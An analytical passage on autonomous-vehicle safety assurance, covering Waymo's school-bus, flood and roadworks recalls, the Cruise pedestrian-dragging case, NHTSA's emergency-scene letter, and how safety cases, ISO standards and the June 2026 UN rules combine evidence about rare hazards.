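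A low crash rate can also hide concentrations of risk, which Koopman calls "risk hot spots" in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* Crash statistics leave out a robotaxi's dangerous behaviour, such as driving past a stopped school bus or blocking a fire engine, unless someone is hurt or something is damaged.

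## Recalls and investigations as reports of missed conditions

Waymo filed three recalls between December 2025 and July 2026, for mistakes near stopped school buses, on flooded roads and at freeway roadworks. A robotaxi recall usually means that the company sends new software to its own cars. The company must also tell NHTSA what went wrong, and its report can identify the triggering condition and sometimes the functional insufficiency behind the failure. Outsiders have to infer the cause when the company has not disclosed it.

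### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), based on a single media report of the incident. Because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

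| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend |
| 22 September | First known case that Waymo attributes to this change |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs a correction across the fleet |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 cars |
| Mid-January 2026 | The Austin school district has counted 24 violations since August |
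| 25 March | Another Waymo car passes a stopped school bus in Austin |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the correction was adequate |

Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have long had a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. After the August release, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the path.

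In the terms of ISO 21448, this looks like an insufficiency of specification. The requirements apparently did not make clear enough that waiting for children takes precedence over making room for a bus, and the new prediction method turned a dormant conflict between the two rules into a frequent one. The correction supports this inference, since the new software no longer prioritizes making room over staying put. The condition was foreseeable, and a set of stopped-bus scenarios run on every new release should have exposed the problem. Either Waymo had no such set, or the set lacked the situations that the new predictor got wrong.

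### Did the correction work?

The earliest evidence against the correction doesn't show that it failed. In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the school district's lawyers count 19 violations, five of them after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place. In one of the five, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. A news report, *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*, dates these five to after 17 November, when Waymo finished installing the update, but that cannot be right, because the last of the 19 happened on 14 November, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Waymo's assurance was therefore premature, and some of the five cars may still have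 been running the old software.

In the recall report, Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour it had corrected, the last of them also on 14 November. More worryingly, if each of the district's 19 violations led to a citation, at least seven had a different cause, or one that Waymo had not established. The release included other improvements around school buses, but correcting one cause could not be expected to prevent all the violations.

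In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two cars. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). A test of this size could not have shown much, because even 100 staged encounters without a mistake would be compatible, by the zero-failure rule, with a car that passes one stopped bus in 33. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Waymo also collected data on the district's buses that month, apparently to improve how its cars recognise the signals. If so, some cars had trouble seeing or interpreting the signals, which is a separate problem from making room for the bus.

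The other known cases suggest further causes. Waymo said that the Atlanta car could not see the lights or the stop sign because the bus was partly blocking the driveway. On 12 January, a car stopped correctly and drove on only after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. According to the NTSB, the district reported another incident two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route.

Still, the violations became less frequent. Before the update, Austin recorded about 1.5 a week. The district had issued 25 tickets by early March, so about six violations came in the roughly 13 weeks of school after the update, compared with about 20 expected at the old rate. If Waymo's cars met about as many buses as before, the update and whatever else the company changed that winter seem to have cut violations by roughly 70%.

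The inquiry that NHTSA opened in November 2026 seems to contradict this, because most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. But that does not necessarily mean the incident rate rose. Based on NHTSA's and Waymo's mileage figures, the fleet had driven roughly 135 million miles by the time of the update, and about as many again by the end of June 2026. The faulty release had also been in wide use for only about two months before Waymo replaced it.

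NHTSA's total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), an unsigned blog post based on the filing. It is probably larger than the public record suggests. If NHTSA counted all 19 early Austin violations, at least 20 more incidents must have come after the update to make a majority. Austin had publicly reported about seven of these by the end of March, and Atlanta's schools recorded six in all, too few to make up the difference.

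Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March, a period of about 20 school weeks. If Austin's cameras caught every violation, the zero-failure rule would imply a rate below 0.15 violations a week there, a tenth of the rate before the update. That would be a success, although the evidence is Waymo's own statement and the improvement took at least four months longer than the company had led the district to expect.

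The district had asked for a quicker measure. It wanted Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Such a pause would work even if nobody knew the cause. On 24 November, an NHTSA official asked in an email, published as *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), whether Waymo would agree to the pause and whether it planned a recall. Waymo refused the pause, but its safety board decided on the recall eight days after the email, having looked at how often human drivers pass school buses.

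### Flooded roads

Waymo did restrict its service after a flood, on the same day. On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi in San Antonio drove into a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit and was swept into a creek, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo recalls its fleet of robotaxis*. The software had detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall covers 3,791 cars.

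The insufficiency lay in the car's response. The car already had the information, so neither a better detector nor a monitor that merely recognised the danger would have helped. Waymo does not explain why its cars slowed instead of stopping on faster roads. A plausible reason is that stopping for every suspicious puddle at 40 mph risks a rear-end collision, so Waymo chose slowing as a compromise, although it is inadequate for floods.

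While it worked on a permanent remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. This removes part of the ODD without improving the car, and it depends on predicting which roads will flood. These measures may not have been enough. In May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because robotaxis were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

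### Freeway roadworks

The roadworks recall covers 3,871 cars and began with six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April 2026. Cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars identified closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

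Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software may have either failed to recognise the roadworks or given priority to avoiding some other freeway hazard. The first is a performance insufficiency. The second resembles the school-bus problem because one reasonable goal overrode a more important one. The roadworks fault affected software dating back to March 2022, whereas the school-bus fault was introduced in a single release.

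Waymo improved recognition, changed the priorities, made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in roadworks, and gave remote staff more ways to help, so the remedy was broader than a patch for particular cones. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June. On 5 November, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and that Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere. According to Waymo, the events on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions.

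All 13 entries in the recall report date from just three days, because cars running the same software met the same roadworks. Salako and Zhao warn about this kind of clustering. It makes a period without failures weak evidence that a remedy works, since a fleet can drive for months without meeting an awkward arrangement of cones and then have seven failures in a day.

### A power cut, a trapped pedestrian and stationary cars

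In the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo cars blocked intersections where the traffic lights had gone dark. Waymo said its cars are designed to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm, and that requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Each car's caution was sensible, but thousands of cars shared one queue, and the insufficiency appeared only at the level of the fleet. Although a dead traffic light is an ordinary test case and a citywide power cut is foreseeable in a region prone to earthquakes, a single car tested at one dark intersection would have passed. Waymo said it would give its cars information about outages so that they could proceed with less help, but only another large outage can show whether that is enough.

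The most serious robotaxi case involved Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise told NHTSA that its software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, for which the programmed response was to leave the traffic lane. Pulling over was meant to reduce risk, but it caused some of the harm. The sequence was unusual, but it is foreseeable that a person may lie under a car after a collision, and a human driver would normally check before moving. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after such an impact. The new software was never tested for long without drivers, because Cruise had already stopped its driverless service and General Motors gave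 up on robotaxis a year later.

With driver assistance, the human supervisor can also fail. NTSB (2026) investigated fatal crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia in which cars in hands-free mode ran into stationary vehicles. The safety issues it lists include drunk driving, weak driver monitoring and deficiencies in how Ford implemented its BlueCruise system. The agency wants Ford to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to set limits that curb excessive speeding. This implies that drivers could use BlueCruise with that braking off or while driving well above the speed limit.

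The explanation for why the cars did not stop by themselves is partly inferred. Driver-assistance systems have long had trouble with stationary vehicles when travelling at high speed, because their radar software tends to discard echoes from things that don't move, such as bridges and signs. A stopped car in a traffic lane is a highly foreseeable hazard, and so is an inattentive driver, since ISO 21448 treats inattention as foreseeable misuse. The NTSB also wants driver monitoring that can distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, and that adds up many short glances away. Its recommendations to Ford cover only new vehicles, so they would not change the cars already on the road.

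### "Edge cases" and NHTSA's letter

On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin. A police officer drove the car away within two minutes, and officials said the delay did not significantly affect the response. Four months later, NHTSA (2026) sent developers of driverless systems a letter about automated cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, called these failures a clear pattern.

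In the letter, dated 8 July, Morrison calls the inability to detect and handle such situations a "functional insufficiency" and adds that "[e]mergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" He doesn't cite ISO 21448, but "functional insufficiency" is the standard's own term, and by his description emergency scenes should be treated as known hazardous scenarios. A developer can miss some unknown hazardous scenarios and still argue that the residual risk is acceptable, but known ones belong in the hazard analysis and in the tests before release. If a car fails at an emergency scene, the analysis or the tests were inadequate, and the developer cannot attribute the failure to the many rare scenarios that are hard to foresee.

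Emergency scenes are rare for any one car, but that is a weak defence for developers who run large fleets. If one mile in 3,000 is unusual, as in Waymo's own recordings, a fleet driving four million miles a week covers more than 1,300 such miles. Waymo also had reason to expect floods and roadworks, since its 2025 dataset of rare scenes already included them.

A stronger reply is that a common category can contain uncommon cases. Fire engines, hoses, flares and gesturing officers can stand in any arrangement, so no two scenes give a learned driving function quite the same input. Testing a hundred of them would leave many arrangements untried, just as a catalogue with full coverage can miss the pale coat. Morrison is right that developers have to test for emergency scenes before release, but passing those tests would not make the category safe, because it contains part of the long tail of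 rare cases.

The label "edge case" is also easily applied to situations that every learner driver has to know about. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* uses it for Waymo cars that drove past lowered railway crossing arms.

NHTSA planned to meet the developers by the end of July to hear their solutions, and said it would keep using its enforcement powers. The highway patrol incident in San Francisco happened four months after the letter. California now wants evidence that Waymo's cars can detect and respond to both emergency vehicles and roadworks before it lifts the freeway ban.

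### Fixing failures one at a time

In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman counts at least two failed attempts to stop Waymo's vehicles from passing stopped school buses, which they had done dozens of times. The problem had at least three causes: a conflict between two rules, a blocked view of the signals and a mistake by a remote agent. Errors in recognizing the signals were probably a fourth. The attempts likely failed because removing one cause left the others in place.

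This makes the heavy-tail argument somewhat worse for developers, because Koopman's arithmetic depends on each repair completely removing one type of surprise. In the school-bus case, engineers knew the type, had video of it and had a school district willing to lend them buses, yet violations continued for at least four months. Engineers would have far fewer recordings of a rarer type. The August release also introduced a new fault through an update to the prediction method, so the set of possible failures isn't fixed.

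A correction does, however, reach every car at once, whereas a ticket changes the behaviour of one driver. The assistant chief of the Austin school district's police told the Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning", but the district still records about 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers. If Waymo's cars have had no citations since March, repeated repair has achieved what tickets have not. This method can work for a condition that is common, conspicuous and seldom fatal on the first occasion, but it is a poor way to deal with hazards such as a person under the car.

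The roadworks case suggests that broader repairs are not reliably better. Slowing down whenever roadworks seem possible is a sensible general response, but three cars still drove into a closure. If their software did not recognise the roadworks, the rule would never have taken effect. Waymo has not disclosed whether this happened.

### What the case files leave out

Austin probably looks worse than other cities because its school district monitors violations more closely. All 519 of the district's buses have had cameras since 2024, and a district without cameras would record few violations however Waymo's cars behaved. Incidents involving driver assistance also go unrecorded, on a larger scale. The NTSB found that manufacturers do not always learn of crashes they are supposed to report, and recommends that new cars notify them automatically.

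Case files also lack a denominator, the number of times a car encountered the situation in question. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (December 2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. Without that number, nobody can say whether Waymo's cars pass stopped buses more or less often than people do. People commit the vast majority of violations in Austin, but they also do the vast majority of the driving. Waymo answered criticism in The Independent by pointing to its low rate of crashes that injure pedestrians. That rate is a real achievement, but it doesn't show how often its cars pass a stopped school bus.

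The public learns about causes mostly from the company that made the mistake. NHTSA's recall form has a field for describing the cause, and Waymo left it empty in all three of its reports, although the school-bus report explains the cause under another heading. After the power cut, Waymo first claimed confidentiality for its data on stopped cars, then later released the data voluntarily. It also cautioned that, without an expert review of each stop, it is not always possible to be certain whether a car needed the help it received. Cruise went further in 2023, when its first reports to NHTSA left out that the car had dragged the pedestrian, and it later paid a $1.5 million penalty. An engineer at another company who wanted to add that scenario to a test catalogue would have learned from those reports only that a Cruise car had hit someone.

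## How the evidence is combined in safety cases and approval rules

When the carmaker wants to sell its car in the snowy city, it may have test drives, local recordings, a scenario catalogue, simulations and a run-time monitor. Each covers part of the risk to pedestrians. The carmaker argues in a safety case that together they are enough, and in many countries an authority must accept that argument before the car can go on sale.

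### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A safety case divides one large claim into smaller ones until evidence can settle each of them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is true or false, such as "the car detects at least 99.9% of pedestrians in falling snow in time to brake". Evidence is a record that establishes a fact, such as a log of 3,000 staged encounters without a miss. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the log to the claim, and here it has two steps. First, under the zero-failure rule, 3,000 successes without a miss support a detection rate of at least 99.9% at 95% confidence. Second, the carmaker assumes that the staged pedestrians resemble real ones. This assumption is much weaker than the statistics and is easy to leave unstated.

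A defeater is a reason why a claim may be false or why the evidence may not support it. If a later trial shows the car missing one pedestrian in 50, the claim is wrong. If the team tested an older version of the network, the log comes from a different detector. If every staged pedestrian stood on a cleared pavement, the log may be accurate but still be weak evidence about people in front of a snowbank. The counter-hypotheses that Glasmacher and colleagues attach to their scenario list are also defeaters. The safety case's author has to refute each defeater, narrow the claim, or count the doubt as part of the residual risk.

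Engineers developed safety cases for fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where designs are stable and the ways they fail are largely known. Lee and colleagues, writing mainly about generative AI, argue that AI doesn't meet these conditions, because developers discover what a model can do only after training it and often have no right answer to test it against. A pedestrian detector is easier to test, since people can check whether anyone was in the road. But its maker also has to discover its failures by testing, and must revisit the safety case after every retraining.

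### A safety case for the snowy city

The top claim might be that the car poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians in the second city, in snowfall up to a stated intensity. The carmaker could support this claim with five smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| The data represent the city's pedestrians, including in snow | Local recordings sorted by condition, dataset experiments, estimates of unseen types | One winter may not resemble the next, and the supplier chose the types |
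| The car handles every known triggering condition | Staged encounters, catalogue tests, simulation checked against recordings | The detector may fail between the tested values |
| Unlisted scenarios add acceptably little risk | Driving in snow without a hazardous event, the rate of surprises | The distance driven in snow is far too short |
| The car recognises conditions it cannot handle and responds safely | Snowfalls detected, false alarms counted, tests with withheld categories such as sledges | Real surprises may not resemble the withheld categories |
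| The carmaker finds and corrects remaining problems quickly | The reporting process, the history of earlier corrections | The car may not record a near miss with someone it never detected |

Recalls and investigations of other companies' cars help with the second claim because they reveal triggering conditions. Another fleet's crash record helps with the third claim only if that fleet runs similar software and drives in snow.

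The third claim is the hardest to support. Showing that the car has serious crashes in snow no more often than human drivers do takes about 14 million miles of snow driving without a serious crash. That distance is enough only if the whole limit is available for unlisted scenarios, but known conditions also cause some harm. If the carmaker reserves half of the limit for known conditions, the distance doubles to about 29 million miles. A hundred cars would need almost 16 months of uninterrupted snowfall to drive that far.

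Excluding heavy snow from the ODD makes the third claim easier to support, because the claim then covers fewer situations. But some of the risk falls under the fourth claim instead, and the exclusion reduces that risk only if the monitor works.

Confidence in the top claim also falls as it depends on more claims. Suppose it needs five smaller claims to all be true, and each is 95% likely to be true. The top claim is then 77% likely to be true if the five are independent, and 75% likely in the worst case. To guarantee 95% for the top claim, the carmaker would need 99% for each of the five.

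The carmaker could probably use one winter's evidence to defend a narrower top claim, such as low-speed driving in light snow with a safety driver. It could not defend the original claim, because nothing in the table fills the gap in the third row before release.

### Evidence with a shared blind spot

The table looks stronger than it is if several kinds of evidence come from the same recordings. A supplier might test the detector on held-out images, build the scenario catalogue from the same drives, and train a world model on them to simulate more drives. If the recordings never included a child on a sledge, a detector that can't recognise one can still pass all three tests, because the case is missing from each.

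Suppose that, before testing, a carmaker considers a detector equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe detector would pass every test, while an unsafe one would have a 20% chance of passing each test.

- After one pass, the probability that the detector is unsafe falls from 50% to 17%.
- After three passes in independent tests, it falls to 0.8%.
- Now suppose that 15 of the 20 percentage points come from hazards missing from the recordings, and therefore from all three tests. After three passes, the probability is still 13%.

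The second and third tests then reduce the doubt by only four points, although a reader who treated them as independent would think the detector almost certainly safe. A carmaker should therefore record where each piece of evidence came from and consider what all the evidence would miss. Another company's recordings, crash records or data from a different type of sensor would add more than a third test built on the same drives.

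A UN task force on sharing information about scenarios is due to hold its first meeting on 17 December 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. Sharing helps only if the contributors collected their scenarios independently.

### What the newer standards add

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the car industry's safety standards to AI. Its most useful addition for a learned detector is a life cycle for datasets. Engineers specify what a dataset must contain, then design, build, verify, validate and maintain it, much as they would with software. Among other things, they have to consider whether the data are representative and complete, and whether the test data are independent of the training data.

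For the snowy city, a dataset requirement might specify several thousand pedestrians in falling snow, including children on sledges, filmed on streets that the training drives never used. Verification checks whether the dataset meets this requirement, and validation checks whether the requirement suits the intended use. A dataset without snow could pass verification if the requirement didn't mention snow, but it should fail validation for this city. The developer still has to decide how many examples of each rare condition are enough, which depends on learning curves that researchers have hardly measured.

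Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm warn in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) that carmakers may leave learned components out of this work altogether. ISO 26262 rates a hazard by the severity of the harm, how often the situation occurs and how easily people can control it. Hazards with a low rating are labelled QM, for quality management, and get no safety integrity level. The paper describes a hands-off driver-assistance feature whose perception software wrongly judges that the car is within its ODD. The fault analysis rated this error QM because the driver remains responsible, but the SOTIF analysis found that it could cause severe injuries and required an assessment of the residual risk.

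They assumed for the example that this risk was too high, so the example doesn't show how common the problem is. But ISO 26262's rating table supports their concern. Even a life-threatening hazard can get a QM rating if people can normally control it and the situation is very improbable. This works badly for the long tail of rare situations, because a carmaker could dismiss a thousand of them one at a time without adding up their risk.

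Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, the American standard for driverless vehicles, first published in 2020. The standard provides long lists of topics that a safety case must address, which makes omissions easier to spot. It requires an independent assessment but sets no pass mark for road tests.

UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims. For example, the carmaker could count how often the detector misses a pedestrian whom the laser scanner finds in snow. If the count exceeds a set threshold, the claim about snow has failed, even if the car braked every time and nobody was hurt. The carmaker would therefore discover the problem much earlier than it would by tracking crash rates.

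ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance on designing, testing and monitoring automated driving systems at levels 3 and 4. Its contents list, in ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, includes a layered structure for the safety case. The scope in BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems* exempts systems already in operation or under development when the document appeared, so the guidance will take years to apply to most cars.

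### Uncertainty and Waymo's method

A carmaker may estimate that its car seriously injures one pedestrian per 100 million kilometres. That estimate is the residual risk. Simon Burton and John McDermid use the term residual uncertainty for how far the true figure could be from the estimate. In Fraunhofer IKS's *Closing the gaps*, they propose criteria for deciding when to deploy a complex system despite this uncertainty, while continuing to reduce it after deployment. They look for its causes in the technology and its users, in management and operations, and in regulation. For instance, a rule that rewards companies for releasing early can weaken a safety case as much as a poor test can.

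In their 2023 paper *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Benjamin Herd examine three things that people can take for granted in a safety argument: its description of the context, its evidence and its inferences. They conclude that a developer needs both measurements and qualitative reasoning, and must keep refining the argument after release. A measured miss rate for the detector in snow is of little use without a reason to believe that the test snow resembled the city's.

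Waymo described its approach in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023). The company looks for hazards at three levels: the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and the running of the service. It sets acceptance criteria for these, revises the safety case throughout the system's life, and separately assesses whether the argument and its evidence are credible. Including the running of the service is sensible, as the San Francisco power cut showed.

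The paper explains the method but does not include the evidence Waymo used for any release, so outsiders can judge the method mainly by its results. Waymo's low injury rate suggests the method works, but its cars began passing stopped school buses after the August 2025 software release, which presumably went through the same review.

### Driving systems that follow instructions

Vision-language-action systems, which turn images and text into driving actions, bring hazards that older safety cases do not cover. For example, a passenger might tell the car to reverse while a child is standing behind it. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) propose a method called RAISE to address these hazards. They list what the system should do, the situations it may be in and the effects of both dangerous and safe instructions. They then use this information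 to fill in two argument templates, one for showing that the system rejects dangerous instructions and one for showing that it accepts suitable ones. The second matters because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first.

They applied the method to SimLingo, a camera-based driving model that runs in the CARLA simulator. The nine situations they analysed are manoeuvres such as changing lane, overtaking and reversing, and don't include weather or the appearance of road users. The claim that SimLingo processes camera images properly is only one of several goals in the safety case. The resulting case addresses a new hazard but barely addresses the old one, a pedestrian the system does not see. Its top claim also applies only in the simulator.

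A safety case is also harder to make for a single network that does everything. The carmaker in the snowy city can count missing bounding boxes, but an end-to-end planner may never draw any. Japan raised this problem at a UN working group in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's paper lists three difficulties with such a system: seeing how it decides, reproducing its behaviour and finding the cause of an accident. Japan proposes identifying the issues first, then considering whether the rules need specific requirements.

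### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations, WP.29, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. It voted twice because countries belong to two different agreements. The rules are UN Regulation No. 185 under the 1958 agreement, which allows a car approved in one country to be sold in the others without further controls. The same rules are Global Technical Regulation No. 26 under the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition of approvals and is the only one of the two that the United States, China and Canada belong to. The Korea Herald reports that the first vote was unanimous and that 13 countries voted for the rules under the 1998 agreement.

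The main parts were already in the January draft, which the law firm Sidley summarises in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*:

- **Safety management system:** the maker runs an audited system for managing safety from development to the end of the car's life.
- **Safety case:** the maker presents claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk.
- **Credible tests:** the maker combines simulation, track tests and road tests, and shows how far the simulation can be trusted.
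- **Monitoring in service:** the maker investigates safety-relevant events, reports them to the authorities and uses them to update its list of hazards.

The car must also record safety data. Some requirements cover driving itself, such as that the system must not cause a collision, but the draft sets no numerical limit on risk.

The benchmark is a "competent and careful" human driver. This is a stricter standard than the average driver, but it is harder to use because nobody knows the crash rate of competent and careful drivers. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let each manufacturer explain how it applies the benchmark, without presuming any one method is best. Two manufacturers could then meet the same requirement with very different levels of risk.

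Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object (at least 13 of the 62), the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. The guidance on how to interpret it will probably come later, since GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for its possible adoption. The first authorities to apply the regulation may therefore have only a draft to guide them.

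The working group also expects at least two rounds of amendments. Britain has already listed requirements in the regulation that have no provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. What to measure in service is also undecided. The European Commission presented a study of American drivers that covered 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one case of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead would rank them correctly about 88% of the time. Such an indicator can warn of trouble before anyone is hurt, but it depends on the car detecting the other road user.

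### Scenarios and new operating areas

The UN rules leave the choice of scenarios largely to the maker. Authorities can run their own confirmatory tests, and a European Commission proposal, *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), links these tests to the system's ODD and to the scenarios and claims in the safety case. That lets an assessor test a claim that looks weak. But an assessor who relies on the maker's scenarios may also miss the same situations the maker missed.

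Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* interprets the regulation as requiring proof that tests cover the operational design domain (ODD), and says that miles driven don't count as evidence. Foretellix sells scenario-testing tools, so this reading suits its business. The reading also goes too far, because the rules call for evidence from road tests, among other kinds.

A manufacturer must describe the ODD's geographical limits, roads, weather and traffic, so adding a snowy city changes the description that the safety case has to support. Draft guidance on the safety case refers to "no new behaviours or traffic flows", which seems to be a condition for using evidence from one place in another. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records a proposal to add traffic density and the types of moving object. This would be an improvement, since a new city may have types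 of moving object, such as sledges, that the first one lacked. But the comparison also has to include what the sensors receive, because a pedestrian in a pale coat in front of a snowbank involves no new behaviour, traffic flow or type of object.

Mutual recognition makes the issue more pressing. At a UN session in January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the competencies required of approval authorities are also required of countries that receive an approved car. Britain answered that only the authority granting the approval needs them. A country with long winters may thus depend on the judgement of one that seldom has snow. The European Transport Safety Council objected to a draft EU act on similar grounds. It argued that an audit is not enough to show that a car follows another country's traffic rules, and wanted tests on that country's roads.

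### Europe, China and the United States

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and for automated valet parking. Like the UN rules, it requires a safety management system and documents showing that the risk is reasonable, but it goes further in specifying parameters for traffic scenarios. It defines "operational safety" in almost the same way as ISO defines SOTIF, and its examples of hazards include missed detections and fog. Its "critical scenarios" include unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability, so a manufacturer cannot leave out a hazard because it is rare.

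The EU and ISO define unreasonable risk differently. ISO refers to society's moral concepts, while the EU compares the overall risk with that of manually driven vehicles in similar services and situations. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation*, stress that engineers, regulators, lawyers and the public need to share an understanding of such terms. The difference matters for a car that kills fewer people overall but more pedestrians, a case Koopman warns about. Such a car could pass the EU's comparison even though many people would find it morally unacceptable.

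An annex to the EU regulation gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative limit. By the zero-failure rule, a maker would need 30 million hours of driving without a death to show that its system meets this limit. That would take a hundred cars 34 years of driving day and night, so the maker has to rely on the rest of the safety case.

China published the final version of its mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new types of level 3 and level 4 vehicle from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. According to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), the industry ministry said that the national standards would build on the UN rules with more detailed requirements. For instance, a car making a minimal risk manoeuvre must be able to change lanes and should aim to stop at the roadside, or in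 its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. An authority can test this more easily than a general duty to avoid unreasonable risk, but the car still has to recognise that it needs to stop.

The United States voted for the global rules but has no federal approval process for automated driving. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which by law must be objective. Sidley therefore expects the US will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. A manufacturer needs a federal exemption only if its vehicle does not meet an existing standard, for example because it has no conventional controls.

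For such vehicles, NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes operating permissions that the agency can change as the system develops. This suits a move to a snowy city, because the agency could allow driving on dry streets first and in snow once the maker has evidence. But an ordinary car with an automated driving system added does not need such a permission. NHTSA has begun work on performance requirements and plans voluntary guidance with a possible chapter on safety cases. It will accept comments until at least July 2027.

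### Arguments or fixed tests?

A fixed test is easy to understand and treats every maker alike, but a supplier can train for it. If the snow test used a particular dummy in a dark coat, a few hundred images of that dummy might be enough to pass without making the system safer for the woman in the pale coat. A fixed list of tests also has the same completeness problem as any other scenario catalogue, and it would have to suit both a parking system and a motorway truck. A maker can tailor a safety case to the system and its ODD, and must state assumptions that others can challenge. AAMVA (2026), which represents American vehicle administrators, supported the UN draft and preferred it to prescriptive rules. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, also supported it but listed issues to resolve before the US could apply it.

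The main objection to safety cases is that the manufacturer writes the argument and wants it to succeed. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had missed serious dangers and treated the work as paperwork, because they assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe. A carmaker with millions of uneventful miles could easily make the same mistake.

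Independent assessors are supposed to prevent this, but the company knows its system far better than they do and has more computers and data. Much of the evidence is also confidential, so other engineers cannot look for defeaters. An assessor's own tests add little statistical evidence. A car that passes 50 out of 50 confirmatory tests could still fail in almost 6% of such situations, at 95% confidence. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework rather than the definitive validation of the technology, which seems fair.

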